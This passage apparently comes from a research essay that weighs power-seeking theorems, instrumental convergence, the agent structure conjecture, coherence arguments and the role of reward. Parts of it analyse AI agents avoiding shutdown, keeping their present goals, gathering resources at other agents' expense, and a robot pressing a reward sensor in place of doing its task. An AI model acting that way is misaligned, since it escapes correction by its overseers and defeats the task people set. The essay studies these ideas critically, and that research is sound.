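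Now suppose that a single policy must choose a door before it learns the rewards. The left door gives it 0.50 on average. The right door gives it the best of three draws, which averages 0.75, so it should go right. As before, three end states are more likely than one to include a high reward. A policy that knew all four rewards from the start would average 0.80, which is 0.05 more than going right without knowing them and 0.30 more than going left.

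This advantage depends on learning the rewards in time. A policy that still didn't know them in the hall would have to guess which end state to pick, and would average 0.50 behind either door.

### Power and empowerment

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state s by

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

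where R is a reward function, V*(s) is the highest value that any policy can attain from s under R, and E averages over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per round. In the example, the left end state has a power of 0.50 and the hall has a power of 0.75, whatever the discount factor γ. These figures depend on the distribution. If only the left end state ever gave a reward, it would have more power than the hall.

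The definition also counts abilities that agents don't have in practice. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so by this measure anyone choosing a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about. Under this version, an agent can gain power just by learning how its environment works.

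Empowerment is a related measure that does not depend on reward. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. It is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later, or roughly how many bits of the outcome the agent can control. In a deterministic world it equals the logarithm of the number of observably different states the agent can reach, which is 0 bits for the left end state and about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) for the hall. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary. In one of their examples, empowerment alternates between two values depending on whether n is odd or even. Empowerment also does not measure control over the states along the way.

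*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) links this measure to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts the value of its own actions. The claim in the title cannot hold in every environment for empowerment as defined above. If the left end state gives a reward of 1 per round and the others give 0.5, a reward-maximising agent that knows this goes left, into a state with no empowerment. Any general version of the claim must therefore concern a different quantity. Variational methods do use a different quantity, an approximation to mutual information that is easier to compute.

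### The symmetry argument

The main theorems of Turner and colleagues don't require independent draws. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 9 is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18.

The general proof works by swapping rewards between end states. Whenever an assignment makes the left door best, swapping the left reward with that of one chosen end state on the right makes the right door best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so the right door is best in at least as many assignments as the left. The same argument works whenever the options behind one action include a relabelled copy of the options behind another. An option here is a record of how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. "Most reward functions" means that, for every set of rewards, the action with more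 options is best in at least as many assignments as the other action. One swap guarantees only a tie or better, while the three swaps available in the example give 18 to 6.

In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. For most reward functions, a policy that maximises long-run average reward therefore avoids dying immediately, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's score. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that people can switch off, if the model represents being off as a single state that the agent can't leave.

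The theorems assume a finite, fully observed environment and an optimal policy. The result about individual actions also requires that each region be accessible only through its own door. If the policy could return from the left end state to the hall, it would lose very little by choosing the left door. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their power differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Keeping options open therefore matters mainly when the policy cannot undo its actions.

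Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. In an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, as Thorstad describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe to maximise the sum of the regions' utilities. The agent is willing to drain any region to which it is indifferent, and prefers to do so if it can gain more elsewhere. This result depends on the agent's indifference, because an agent that cared enough about every region would leave some resources where they were.

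### Most goals and one general policy

The claim that most goals have optimal policies that keep options open is easy to confuse with the claim that a single policy must keep options open to do well across many environments. The first is about many policies, each built for its own goal, while the second is about one policy with many tasks.

The action that leads to more power can even be optimal for fewer goals. Suppose an express train serves two cities, and a slow train stops at a third city before going on to the same two. The rewards of the three cities are again independent draws between 0 and 1. The best city is on the express line with probability 2/3, and the express gets there sooner, so it is the better choice for most goals. But a passenger who learns the rewards only on board should take the slow train if the delay is short, because the best of three cities averages 0.75 and the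 best of two only 0.67. Turner and colleagues give an environment with the same figures, in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

The second claim fails if the policy knows its goal from the start. In the door example, a goal-conditioned policy that receives all four rewards as input can average 0.80, the highest possible score. To do so, it must go left a quarter of the time, giving up the other three end states. A policy that always goes right to keep its options open averages 0.75.

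It also fails if keeping options open reduces the reward too much. Suppose going through the right door lowers the reward per round by 0.3. A policy that doesn't yet know the rewards then averages 0.45 on the right and 0.50 on the left, so it should go left. Even among policies that know their rewards, only about 45% should now go right. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the delivery. A policy could do well on many such errands without acquiring anything beyond what each one required.

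The second claim is therefore true only for classes of environments where the policy does not yet know its goal, will learn it in time to use its options, and can get or keep those options without giving up too much. Many practical tasks meet these conditions. For example, a household robot that won't receive its instructions until tomorrow has good reason to charge its battery tonight.

### Random desires

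Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, such desires are equally likely to favour either one, even if one act brings far more resources. Biases appear in more complicated decisions. For example, if an agent sees a new prize each day and the game ends when it takes one, it will probably let the first prize go, because its favourite is more likely to be among the later ones.

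Similar reasoning favours an agent keeping its present desires. Suppose the agent would choose prize a if it changed its desires, but could choose either a or b if it kept them. Two of the three possible outcomes then involve keeping its desires, so if each is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps them two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this part of the thesis, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The last bias Gallow identifies is towards acts that leave less to chance.

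None of these is a bias towards survival or resources. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can either stop, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise offers the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires tends to prefer it. Gallow adds that having more options takes more deliberation and may provoke resentment. He also notes that a future without humans might offer an agent fewer choices, since other agents tend to force it to make decisions.

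The roulette example works because random desires are as likely to favour a future in which the agent is dead as any other. But a dead agent cannot finish most of the tasks that people assign, so survival is useful for a much larger share of realistic tasks than of all conceivable desires. This reply depends on which goals agents will have, and Gallow concludes that researchers need to investigate this instead of assuming random desires.

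### Counting reward functions

Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's designers, but the practical question is what will happen given the choices designers actually make. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements of rewards may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function without bad incentives. Thorstad answers that this claim needs its own argument.

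In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) illustrates the problem using a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If he swapped the values he places on these two outcomes, he would be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange his values that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to have become a criminal.

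He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. By the theorem, most reward functions would then favour entering it. In the door example, the left end state could be divided into nine rooms that differ only in their wallpaper. Giving each room an independent reward would raise the left door's share from 1/4 to 9/12, but a sensible agent would value all nine rooms alike, which brings the share back to 1/4. The number of states therefore predicts little until someone decides which differences between states matter to the agent.

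This is a strong objection to using the first claim to predict how future AI systems will behave. It is weaker when applied to a single policy that doesn't yet know its goal, because the environment class supplies the probabilities. If no task in the class rewards one wallpaper over another, the extra rooms add nothing to the policy's expected score.

Power in this sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. Thorstad notes that an agent might want to be in the best possible position to benefit humanity or to drink green tea. An argument that AI systems will disempower humanity must also show that they will seek power to that extreme degree and accept the consequences. He gives the example that money is useful for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

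### Policies that training produces

Training rarely produces optimal policies, and a trained policy need not have its reward function as its goal. According to a footnote in a later version of the 2019 paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, the paper assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and untrue in others.

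Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their theorems apply to any decision procedure that is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a parameter can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. One example takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. This procedure doesn't optimise anything, but changing the number from 1 to any other changes the choice from A to B, so five of the six settings lead to B. A "stubborn" procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the theorems don't apply to it.

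For a trained policy, the parameter could be the reward function, the training data or the goal it receives as input. If training produced the same habits whatever the reward function, we could learn nothing about the policy's behaviour by counting reward functions. However, a goal-conditioned policy that does well on many different goals must be retargetable by its goal input, since a policy that always chose the same door would fail whenever the goal required the other one. If the goals are spread evenly over the four end states, a competent policy goes right for three quarters of them. It could simply look up the correct door for each goal, without any preference for having options.

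## Whether general competence implies planning and goals inside the policy

A policy that picks the right door for every goal might compare the possible outcomes and choose the best, or it might look up the answer. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, by the agent theory research group Dovetail, calls a positive answer a "pre-formal conjecture" because nobody has yet defined its terms well enough to prove or refute it. If the conjecture is true, a system's scores set a lower limit on how much of an agent it is. If it is false, some systems could perform reliably in many environments without agent structure, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

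Garrabrant points out that someone may need an agent-like process to work out what to put in a giant lookup table, so he doesn't treat the table as a direct counterexample. His longer version of the conjecture requires an agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to our attention. Under this version, a Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, could owe its apparent purposefulness to evolution. This version is easier to believe but less useful for predicting behaviour, because a planner that exists only in the policy's past cannot revise the plan when circumstances change.

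### Selection theorems as a programme

John Wentworth proposed selection theorems as a research programme in 2021. Each theorem would describe what kind of agent evolution, training or economic competition tends to produce in a broad class of environments. He expected most of them to cover a single feature, such as how an agent represents its goals, and hoped that researchers could eventually combine them. Many existing results show only that a policy without some feature does worse than another available policy. We can conclude that the feature will appear only if the selection process can also find and keep the better policy.

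In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) writes that the theorem he most wants would show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. Thomas Kwa, another researcher, had offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a proof or disproof.

Wentworth uses "search" to mean a process that takes in a description of a problem, from a fairly broad range of problems, and returns a solution. The process exchanges almost no other information with the rest of the system, and it need not try every action. It can query the world model, a separate component that takes in observations.

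Wentworth's standard excludes theorems that establish only equivalent behaviour, such as the good regulator theorem, and frameworks in which nothing about the environment is hidden. The theorem of Richens and colleagues would fail on both counts, because it recovers transition probabilities from a policy's choices in a fully observed environment. Nayebi gets somewhat closer by deriving "informational modularity" from low average regret when the tests fall into separate blocks. But those divisions come from the tasks, and the result does not split a policy into a world model and a planner.

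Wentworth sets an even higher standard for a disproof, which would have to work in every realistic framework. For example, Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding how arbitrary programs behave. He doesn't think this refutes the conjecture, because real agents and environments aren't arbitrary programs.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint offers several possible counterexamples. A virus can make a whole population cough, and a simple script that exploits a software flaw can take over computers around the world, although neither plans. Adam Jermyn replies that these successes are not robust. People develop immunity and vaccines, and engineers fix the flaw, whereas an agent that could plan would look for another flaw.

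Flint's more serious challenge is a planner that never stores a world model. Suppose the captain of a fishing boat must decide how far out to sail, and the data make it three times as likely that the fish are 2 km out as 6 km out. The captain wants to minimise the expected squared distance from the fish. A conventional agent first calculates the probabilities, 3/4 and 1/4, then finds the best distance, 3 km.

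Flint's agent starts with an arbitrary plan, such as 0 km. It repeatedly samples a candidate world, checks how well that world fits the data, and adjusts the plan slightly to suit it, adjusting more when the fit is better. After many repetitions the plan settles near 3 km, which is the same answer. But the agent never stores the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and someone who read its code might struggle to separate the modelling from the planning.

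The agent still evaluates possible worlds, so it does some modelling. The example therefore counts against the idea that the components must be separate more than against the idea that competence requires modelling and planning. Flint notes that his agent generally needs more computation than the conventional one, and he would like to see a proof that the most efficient version must separate the two tasks.

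In another of Flint's examples, a computer builds robots that follow simple rules, and each day it makes more copies of the designs that collected the most material the day before. This system improves, but it is hard to locate a world model or a planner in it. To speed up the process, engineers could train a predictor on video of the robots and have the computer search for designs with good predicted results. The system would then have an obvious world model and planner. If this pattern is general, limits on time and data may do more to favour agent structure than high scores do. But Flint suspects that this architecture is only one of several that would work.

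### Filtering policies by score and length

Alex Altair, whose work is part of Dovetail's programme, gave the problem a looser mathematical form in 2024. He starts with a class of policies and a varied class of environments, and runs every policy in every environment for t rounds. He then discards every policy whose overall performance falls too far short of the ideal or whose description is longer than n bits. He asks how much agent structure the remaining policies must have, on a scale from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent.

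Altair hopes that the lowest value among the policies that pass the filter approaches 1 as the runs get longer and the permitted shortfall gets smaller. The limit n must be large enough to admit an ideal agent, or the filter might leave no good policies. Altair doesn't define the scale, so his proposal is a template for a conjecture and not yet a statement that someone could prove.

The limit on length is there to remove lookup tables. A table can copy any policy over a limited number of rounds, so no level of performance can exclude it. But it needs a row for each possible history, and the number of histories doubles with each binary observation:

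| Binary observations so far | Possible histories | Storage at one bit per row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 128 bytes |
| 20 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 131 kilobytes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 137 gigabytes |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 million terabytes |

A neural network with a trillion 16-bit parameters could store a table covering every combination of at most 43 binary observations. An 8-by-8-pixel black-and-white picture contains 64. A network that responds well to arbitrary pictures must therefore treat many of them alike according to some rule, which is a kind of structure.

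This argument rules out complete tables, but a partial table may be enough if most histories almost never occur. The argument therefore rules out partial tables only if the environments are varied enough to make many different histories likely. A short description also doesn't imply planning. The rule of following the left wall through a maze fits in one sentence, so the length limit would not exclude it.

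Time limits can even favor stored answers over planning. A search procedure is often short to write down but slow to run, so a policy with plenty of memory and little time may do best by storing many answers, which are available at once, and planning very little. Altair's filter limits the length of a policy but not how much it computes, so a theorem of this form might not apply to a policy that has to act quickly.

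### A theorem about finite automata

A theorem from Dovetail's research fellowship rules out lookup tables without limiting their length. It uses a sequence of environments, each containing the previous one plus new states and goals. A task is a starting state and a goal, and a policy's performance is the sum of its success probabilities over all tasks so far. Robustness is how fast this sum grows as the environment expands.

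In this theorem, a lookup-table policy lists an action for each of a finite number of inputs and takes one default action for every other input. Suppose a city keeps expanding, and each new district adds 100 delivery tasks for a robot. A robot that always turns left completes 10% of the tasks. Another robot has a table that covers everything it needs for the first 1,000 tasks, and it turns left in all other cases. A third robot follows the street signs and completes 90%.

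| Tasks so far | Always left | Table | Street signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 9,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,900 | 900,000 |

The table is the best of the three at first, but its lead over always turning left remains at 900. The proof uses the same reasoning. Every input includes the goal and the starting state, so a finite table can cover only finitely many tasks. In any other task, no row matches and the policy always takes the default action. Its performance therefore cannot exceed that of the default action by more than the number of tasks in the table.

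So a policy that is more robust than every single-action policy is not a lookup table. If "more robust" means a faster growth rate, ignoring constant factors, the street-sign robot doesn't qualify, because its score is always nine times that of turning left. But the argument also supports the stronger conclusion that a policy cannot be a lookup table if its lead over each single-action policy grows without limit, and this covers the street-sign robot.

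The theorem assumes that the policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton reads the goal and the history one symbol at a time, updates its state after each symbol, and takes the action assigned to its final state. If only one action resulted from infinitely many inputs, that action could be the default and a finite table could list all the exceptions. A policy that isn't a table must therefore have at least two actions that each result from infinitely many inputs.

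Suppose the automaton has 50 states. While reading an input of 50 or more symbols, it must return to a state it has already visited, so it goes round a loop. If infinitely many inputs lead to an action, some of them must be at least this long. For each of the two actions, the automaton therefore contains a loop that it can go round any number of times before finishing in a state that produces that action.

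The published conclusion is that the automaton has at least two cycles, which are distinct because they lead to different actions. These cycles need not be separate parts of the machine. For example, if an automaton has two states and switches between them after every symbol, its states form a single ring, yet infinitely many inputs lead to each of its two actions. The safe conclusion is that the automaton uses repeating patterns in its input to choose between at least two actions.

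This result does not show that a policy plans. A robot that turns left if the last signal was green and right if it was red satisfies the conclusion, although it predicts nothing and compares no outcomes. A policy that follows the left wall can satisfy it too. The loops show that a policy uses some similarity between inputs, as any useful rule must. The theorem also concerns the limit as the environment grows without bound, so for any finite set of tasks, a large enough table could still match the best policy as closely as desired.

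The proof also works if the environment stays fixed while the number of goals grows, or if the environments are unrelated. The conclusion is weak partly because the theorem assumes almost nothing about the tasks. Deriving a world model or a planner would probably require tasks that simple rules cannot solve, and a more powerful type of machine than a finite automaton.

### From consistent preferences to goals

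An older argument starts from consistent preferences instead of scores. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between gambles with known probabilities. *Money-Pump Arguments* lists four axioms for gambles with finitely many outcomes: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Completeness means that for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If the agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, one can assign each outcome a number, called a utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

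The utilities come from the preferences. Suppose someone likes a car best and winning nothing least, so these outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0. If that person is indifferent between a bicycle for certain and a 60% chance of the car, the bicycle has a utility of 0.6. The axioms then imply that the person prefers a 70% chance of the bicycle, with an expected utility of 0.42, to a 40% chance of the car, with an expected utility of 0.4. Savage's theorem also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

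Money-pump arguments are meant to show why an agent should satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose a traveller prefers trains to buses, buses to cars and cars to trains, and pays a penny for each exchange. After three exchanges, the traveller can be back with the original ticket and three pence poorer. If evolution or training removes policies that waste resources, the remaining policies should have consistent preferences. They would then act as if they maximised expected utility, which seems to mean that they have goals.

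The claim that an agent must either maximise expected utility or make wasteful choices is disputed. *there are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no existing theorem proves it. *Let's look for coherence theorems* makes the claim more precise and shows that it is false in general.

Completeness is the weakest point. Suppose someone has no preference between a job in Rome and one in Paris, and a £100 bonus for the Rome job would not change this. If the person were indifferent, both versions of the Rome job would have the same utility as the Paris job, and therefore as each other. But the person prefers the version with the bonus, so no single utility function fits these preferences.

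Such a person could swap Rome with the bonus for Paris, and then Paris for Rome without the bonus, losing £100. They can avoid this loss, without having complete preferences, by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up. Defenders of coherence arguments reply that the theorems still constrain agents that satisfy the axioms. The two sides largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether the theorems can be described as showing that agents must either maximise expected utility or waste resources.

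### Shah's objection and the replies

Even if every successful policy maximised expected utility, it might not have goals in any interesting sense. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any deterministic policy, we can define a function that gives 1 point in each round if the action is the one the policy would take given the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 in every round, so it maximises this function, even if all it does is make a robot twitch.

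*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the argument in two premises: all behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Being a utility maximiser therefore doesn't imply being goal-directed. The comment accepts this logic but argues that it misses an important connection between utility maximisation and goal-directedness.

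The theorems rule out more behaviour if utility depends only on the state of the world at a given time. The traveller with the train ticket has then clearly lost something, because the final state is the same as the first except that the traveller has three pence less. If utility can depend on the whole history, the traveller may just like exchanging tickets. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would depend only on the state at a given time, and he points out that such a function cannot capture everything people care about.

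*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace's 2021 reply for AI Impacts, makes a weaker claim than the one Shah rejects. A system that already cares somewhat about outcomes has a reason to remove inconsistencies that prevent it from achieving them. If the traveller wants to keep the pennies and notices the circular trades, they have a reason to stop trading. This could strengthen goals that a policy already has, but it doesn't apply to a twitching robot, which has no goals.

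Another reply appeals to training. Developers usually grade a policy on what it achieves, so training tends to eliminate a policy that goes round in circles. This is a reason to expect policies to be effective at producing particular outcomes, which the theorems do not provide. But it depends on how people train systems, and it would not apply to a policy that they graded only on each separate step.

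One could also exclude Shah's artificial utility functions by requiring utility functions to be short. The function for an arbitrary policy over 20 binary observations needs a separate entry for each of 1,048,576 histories, whereas "win at chess" summarises a huge number of moves in a few words. A goal description is informative when it is much shorter than a list of the behaviour. This criterion distinguishes a chess program from a robot that twitches at random, but it also counts a thermostat as having the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees.

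In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, a system is an agent if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and its internal workings are secondary. Representation theorems cannot settle whether those workings include planning or goals. They show that a system acts as if it had a utility function, which is equally true of a planner and a lookup table of the planner's answers. Wentworth therefore does not count them as progress towards the structural result he is looking for.

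### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers can also look inside trained networks, as Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues did in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Thinking ahead helps because the player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned through reinforcement learning, without an explicit world model or a built-in search procedure.

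The puzzles had four boxes on a board of 8 by 8 squares. The network ran its three layers three times before each move. For every square, Bush and colleagues trained simple probes to read two facts from the network's internal activity: the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were the four directions and "never". Together, the answers for the 64 squares map the network's planned route.

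The probes detected such maps, which developed while the network processed a position. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which resembles a search from both ends at once. When Bush and colleagues altered the internal activity to represent a different route, they could steer the player along it, so the network does use these maps. During training, the maps appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computation before it moved.

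This is good evidence that training can produce planning without anyone building it in. It doesn't confirm all of Wentworth's conjecture, because the network pursued only one type of goal and its search was not clearly separate from its knowledge of the game. It also doesn't show that high scores require planning, since Bush and colleagues examined one type of network in a game that strongly rewards looking ahead.

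Chess provides similar evidence. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero without its usual search procedure. In positions where the network rated a single line of play as best, a simple probe of its internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity for the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. This look-ahead goes beyond reacting to the present position, though it is much less than a full search.

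Other networks succeed by combining simple rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how language models do arithmetic. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and make matching answers more likely. No single neuron solves the problem, but their combined effect usually favours the right answer. The finding shows that a network can answer a wide variety of questions correctly without using the general method a person would teach. It isn't direct evidence about planning, because arithmetic questions don't require a sequence of actions.

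It can be hard to tell from performance which of these explanations applies. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters on 10 million chess games. The network has no explicit search procedure, but it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. The rating doesn't show whether the network looks ahead internally, as Leela's does, or recognises good moves by their similarity to earlier ones. Its training targets were evaluations by Stockfish, a chess program that does search, so its training certainly depended on planning.

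## Whether a general policy must respond to reward or pursue it

A policy that plans must rank possible futures by some standard. Reward seems the obvious standard when it has shaped the policy or determines the policy's score. But "reward" can mean several things, and a policy may depend on it in only some of these senses.

### Four roles of reward

Suppose designers want a robot to put cups on the correct one of two shelves. A sensor sends 1 for each cup on the correct shelf and 0 for each on the other. If the designers add up these numbers to judge the robot, reward is the evaluator's score. If an algorithm uses the numbers to adjust the policy, reward is a training signal. If the robot receives them as input while it works, reward is an observation. And if the robot chooses its actions to get high numbers, reward is the policy's aim.

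Systems combine these roles differently. Reward was a training signal but never an observation for a chess network that learned from wins and losses but takes only the board as input. AIXI has no separate training phase, and reward is both an observation and its aim.

The role of reward can also depend on what counts as the policy. A Q-learning program updates a table of estimates after every reward. If the policy is only the table, reward is a training signal, and each update replaces one policy with another. If the policy includes the updating rule, reward is an observation like any other. *Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between a success metric and a target state. An agent that stops learning when it is deployed only chooses actions from then on, whereas people keep learning from feedback as they act.

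A policy responds to reward if it uses observed rewards as information about what to do next. It pursues reward if it chooses actions for the reward itself, so that it would choose the reward over completing the task if it could have only one.

### Two environments and ten steps

In environment A the left shelf is correct, so action L gives a reward of 1 and action R gives 0. In environment B the right shelf is correct and the rewards are reversed. The robot places ten cups, and both environments have equal weight.

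| Policy | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores reward and always plays L | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Starts with L, repeats what paid, otherwise switches | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Is told the correct shelf in words and ignores reward | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Any policy that ignores reward and has no other clue averages 5. If it plays L with probability p at some step, it earns p in A and 1 − p in B, which averages one half. No policy can do better than the second without being told which environment it is in, because the first cup is a guess and the other nine can earn at most 1 each. The third policy gets a perfect score and doesn't need the sensor.

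A policy must therefore respond to reward when reward is its only source of information about its goal. This is why a policy that ignores its rewards has an AIQ of zero, while the goal-conditioned policies of Richens and colleagues need no reward.

Even when reward is a policy's only clue about its task, the policy doesn't have to pursue it. Suppose a third action, "press", triggers the sensor by hand, giving a reward of 1 without placing a cup. One robot treats reward only as evidence about where the cups belong, so it doesn't press. Another pursues reward itself and presses from the start if it knows that pressing triggers the sensor. Without the third action, both robots behave identically and place an average of 9.5 cups correctly. With it, the first robot still averages 9.5 correct placements, while the second collects a total reward of 10 and places no cups.

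Which robot is better depends on whether the evaluator counts payments or cups. Υ counts payments in every environment, including those with something like a press action, so a policy that declined such payments would lose points. A policy with a near-perfect Υ must therefore behave as if it pursued reward in the environments that carry most of the weight. This conclusion holds because Υ defines reward as the whole task. It doesn't apply to tests in which reward is only a sometimes inaccurate measure of whether the policy has done something else.

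### Reward as a way to train general ability

In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote and dispute this hypothesis in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) repeats Silver and colleagues' example of a squirrel that hides nuts. To keep its hunger low, the squirrel needs perception, memory, motor control and some social intelligence. A designer would not have to specify these abilities one by one, because a simple reward in a rich enough environment would require all of them.

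This combines two claims. The first is that the best policy for such an environment has these abilities, and the theorems on world models and memory support something like it under their own assumptions. The second is that training by reward will find such a policy, and whether it does depends on the learning algorithm and the time available. We can't infer from either claim what the resulting policy aims for. For example, the squirrel's memory can help reduce hunger even if the squirrel never thinks about hunger while it digs.

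TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless", and that its defenders mostly repeat that observed behaviour is consistent with it. The complaint is fair because any behaviour maximises some reward if the reward can depend on the whole history. The hypothesis would be more informative if its defenders specified a reward and an environment in advance and predicted which abilities would appear. *Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further and rejects reward maximisation as a framework for studying intelligence.

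Vamplew and colleagues accept reward but object to reducing it to one number. Suppose an animal can take three routes. One yields 10 units of food and no water, another 10 of water and no food, and the third 4 of each. If the weights on food and water add up to 1, the mixed route always scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5, so no weighted sum selects the mixed route, which is the only one that keeps the animal alive. A reward equal to the smaller of the two totals would select it, and that is still a single number. The example therefore counts against weighted sums more than against single rewards. Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, where any gain in one thing outweighs every gain in another. In general, no single number can represent such priorities.

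The point about changing goals matters more for general competence. If the animal observes only the combined total for food and water, it cannot tell how much came from water, so it has to start learning again when water becomes scarce. If it observes the two amounts separately, it can immediately re-rank the routes. But this is an argument for more informative observations, because an animal with a single reward would have learned the same facts if it could also see the food and water.

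Silver and his co-authors treat reward as sufficient. *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari et al., 2025) argues that training by reward from the start is also necessary. Developers usually train a language model to predict the next word of existing text and only later train it by reward. Han and colleagues suspect that the first stage teaches superficial regularities, which the second stage cannot fully undo.

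Han and colleagues tested this in Go on a 9 by 9 board. One program learned from reward alone. Others first imitated games by the top 100 players and then learned from reward, with a penalty for straying from the imitated play. The reward-only program won every game against a program that only imitated. It won 66% of games against a program with a weak penalty and 92% against one with a strong penalty. Han and colleagues concede that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both methods could reach the same optimal policy. They keep the penalty because language models trained without it tend to produce gibberish that still earns reward.

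In another experiment, a small language model had to pick out which of several vectors was at right angles to a given one. It started at 89% accuracy on test questions. Training by reward raised this to 93%, but practising on example answers before training by reward lowered it to 80%, even though the model got every training question right. This is evidence against practising on bare answers, but not against learning from text, because every version of the model had first learned from text. Han and colleagues call the experiment a proxy, since training a language model from scratch by reward remains very hard. With a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, random attempts almost never earn reward. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use far fewer symbols, but acknowledge that the skills may not carry over to natural language.

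These claims are about training. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) addresses a separate question, whether every goal can be written as a reward. It shows that a Markov reward function can represent preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The fifth requires, roughly, that putting the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount factor that depends only on that experience. If preferences satisfy only the first four, a reward still exists, but computing it may require the whole history.

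Bowling and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a system able to achieve every goal would have to maximise reward at least implicitly. The robot that was told the correct shelf maximises reward in this sense, since it earns all ten payments without observing any of them. A system can therefore maximise reward implicitly without pursuing it.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, who co-wrote the theorems about power, argues that training a policy with reward probably doesn't make it pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), he calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, it would prefer the reward for eating pizza without the pizza to eating the pizza without the reward. Because this definition depends on the agent's choices, an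 agent can be a reward optimizer even if it has no explicit representation of reward.

Turner starts from what reward does during training. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, changes each parameter θ of a policy by

α · r · ∂ log π(a)/∂θ,

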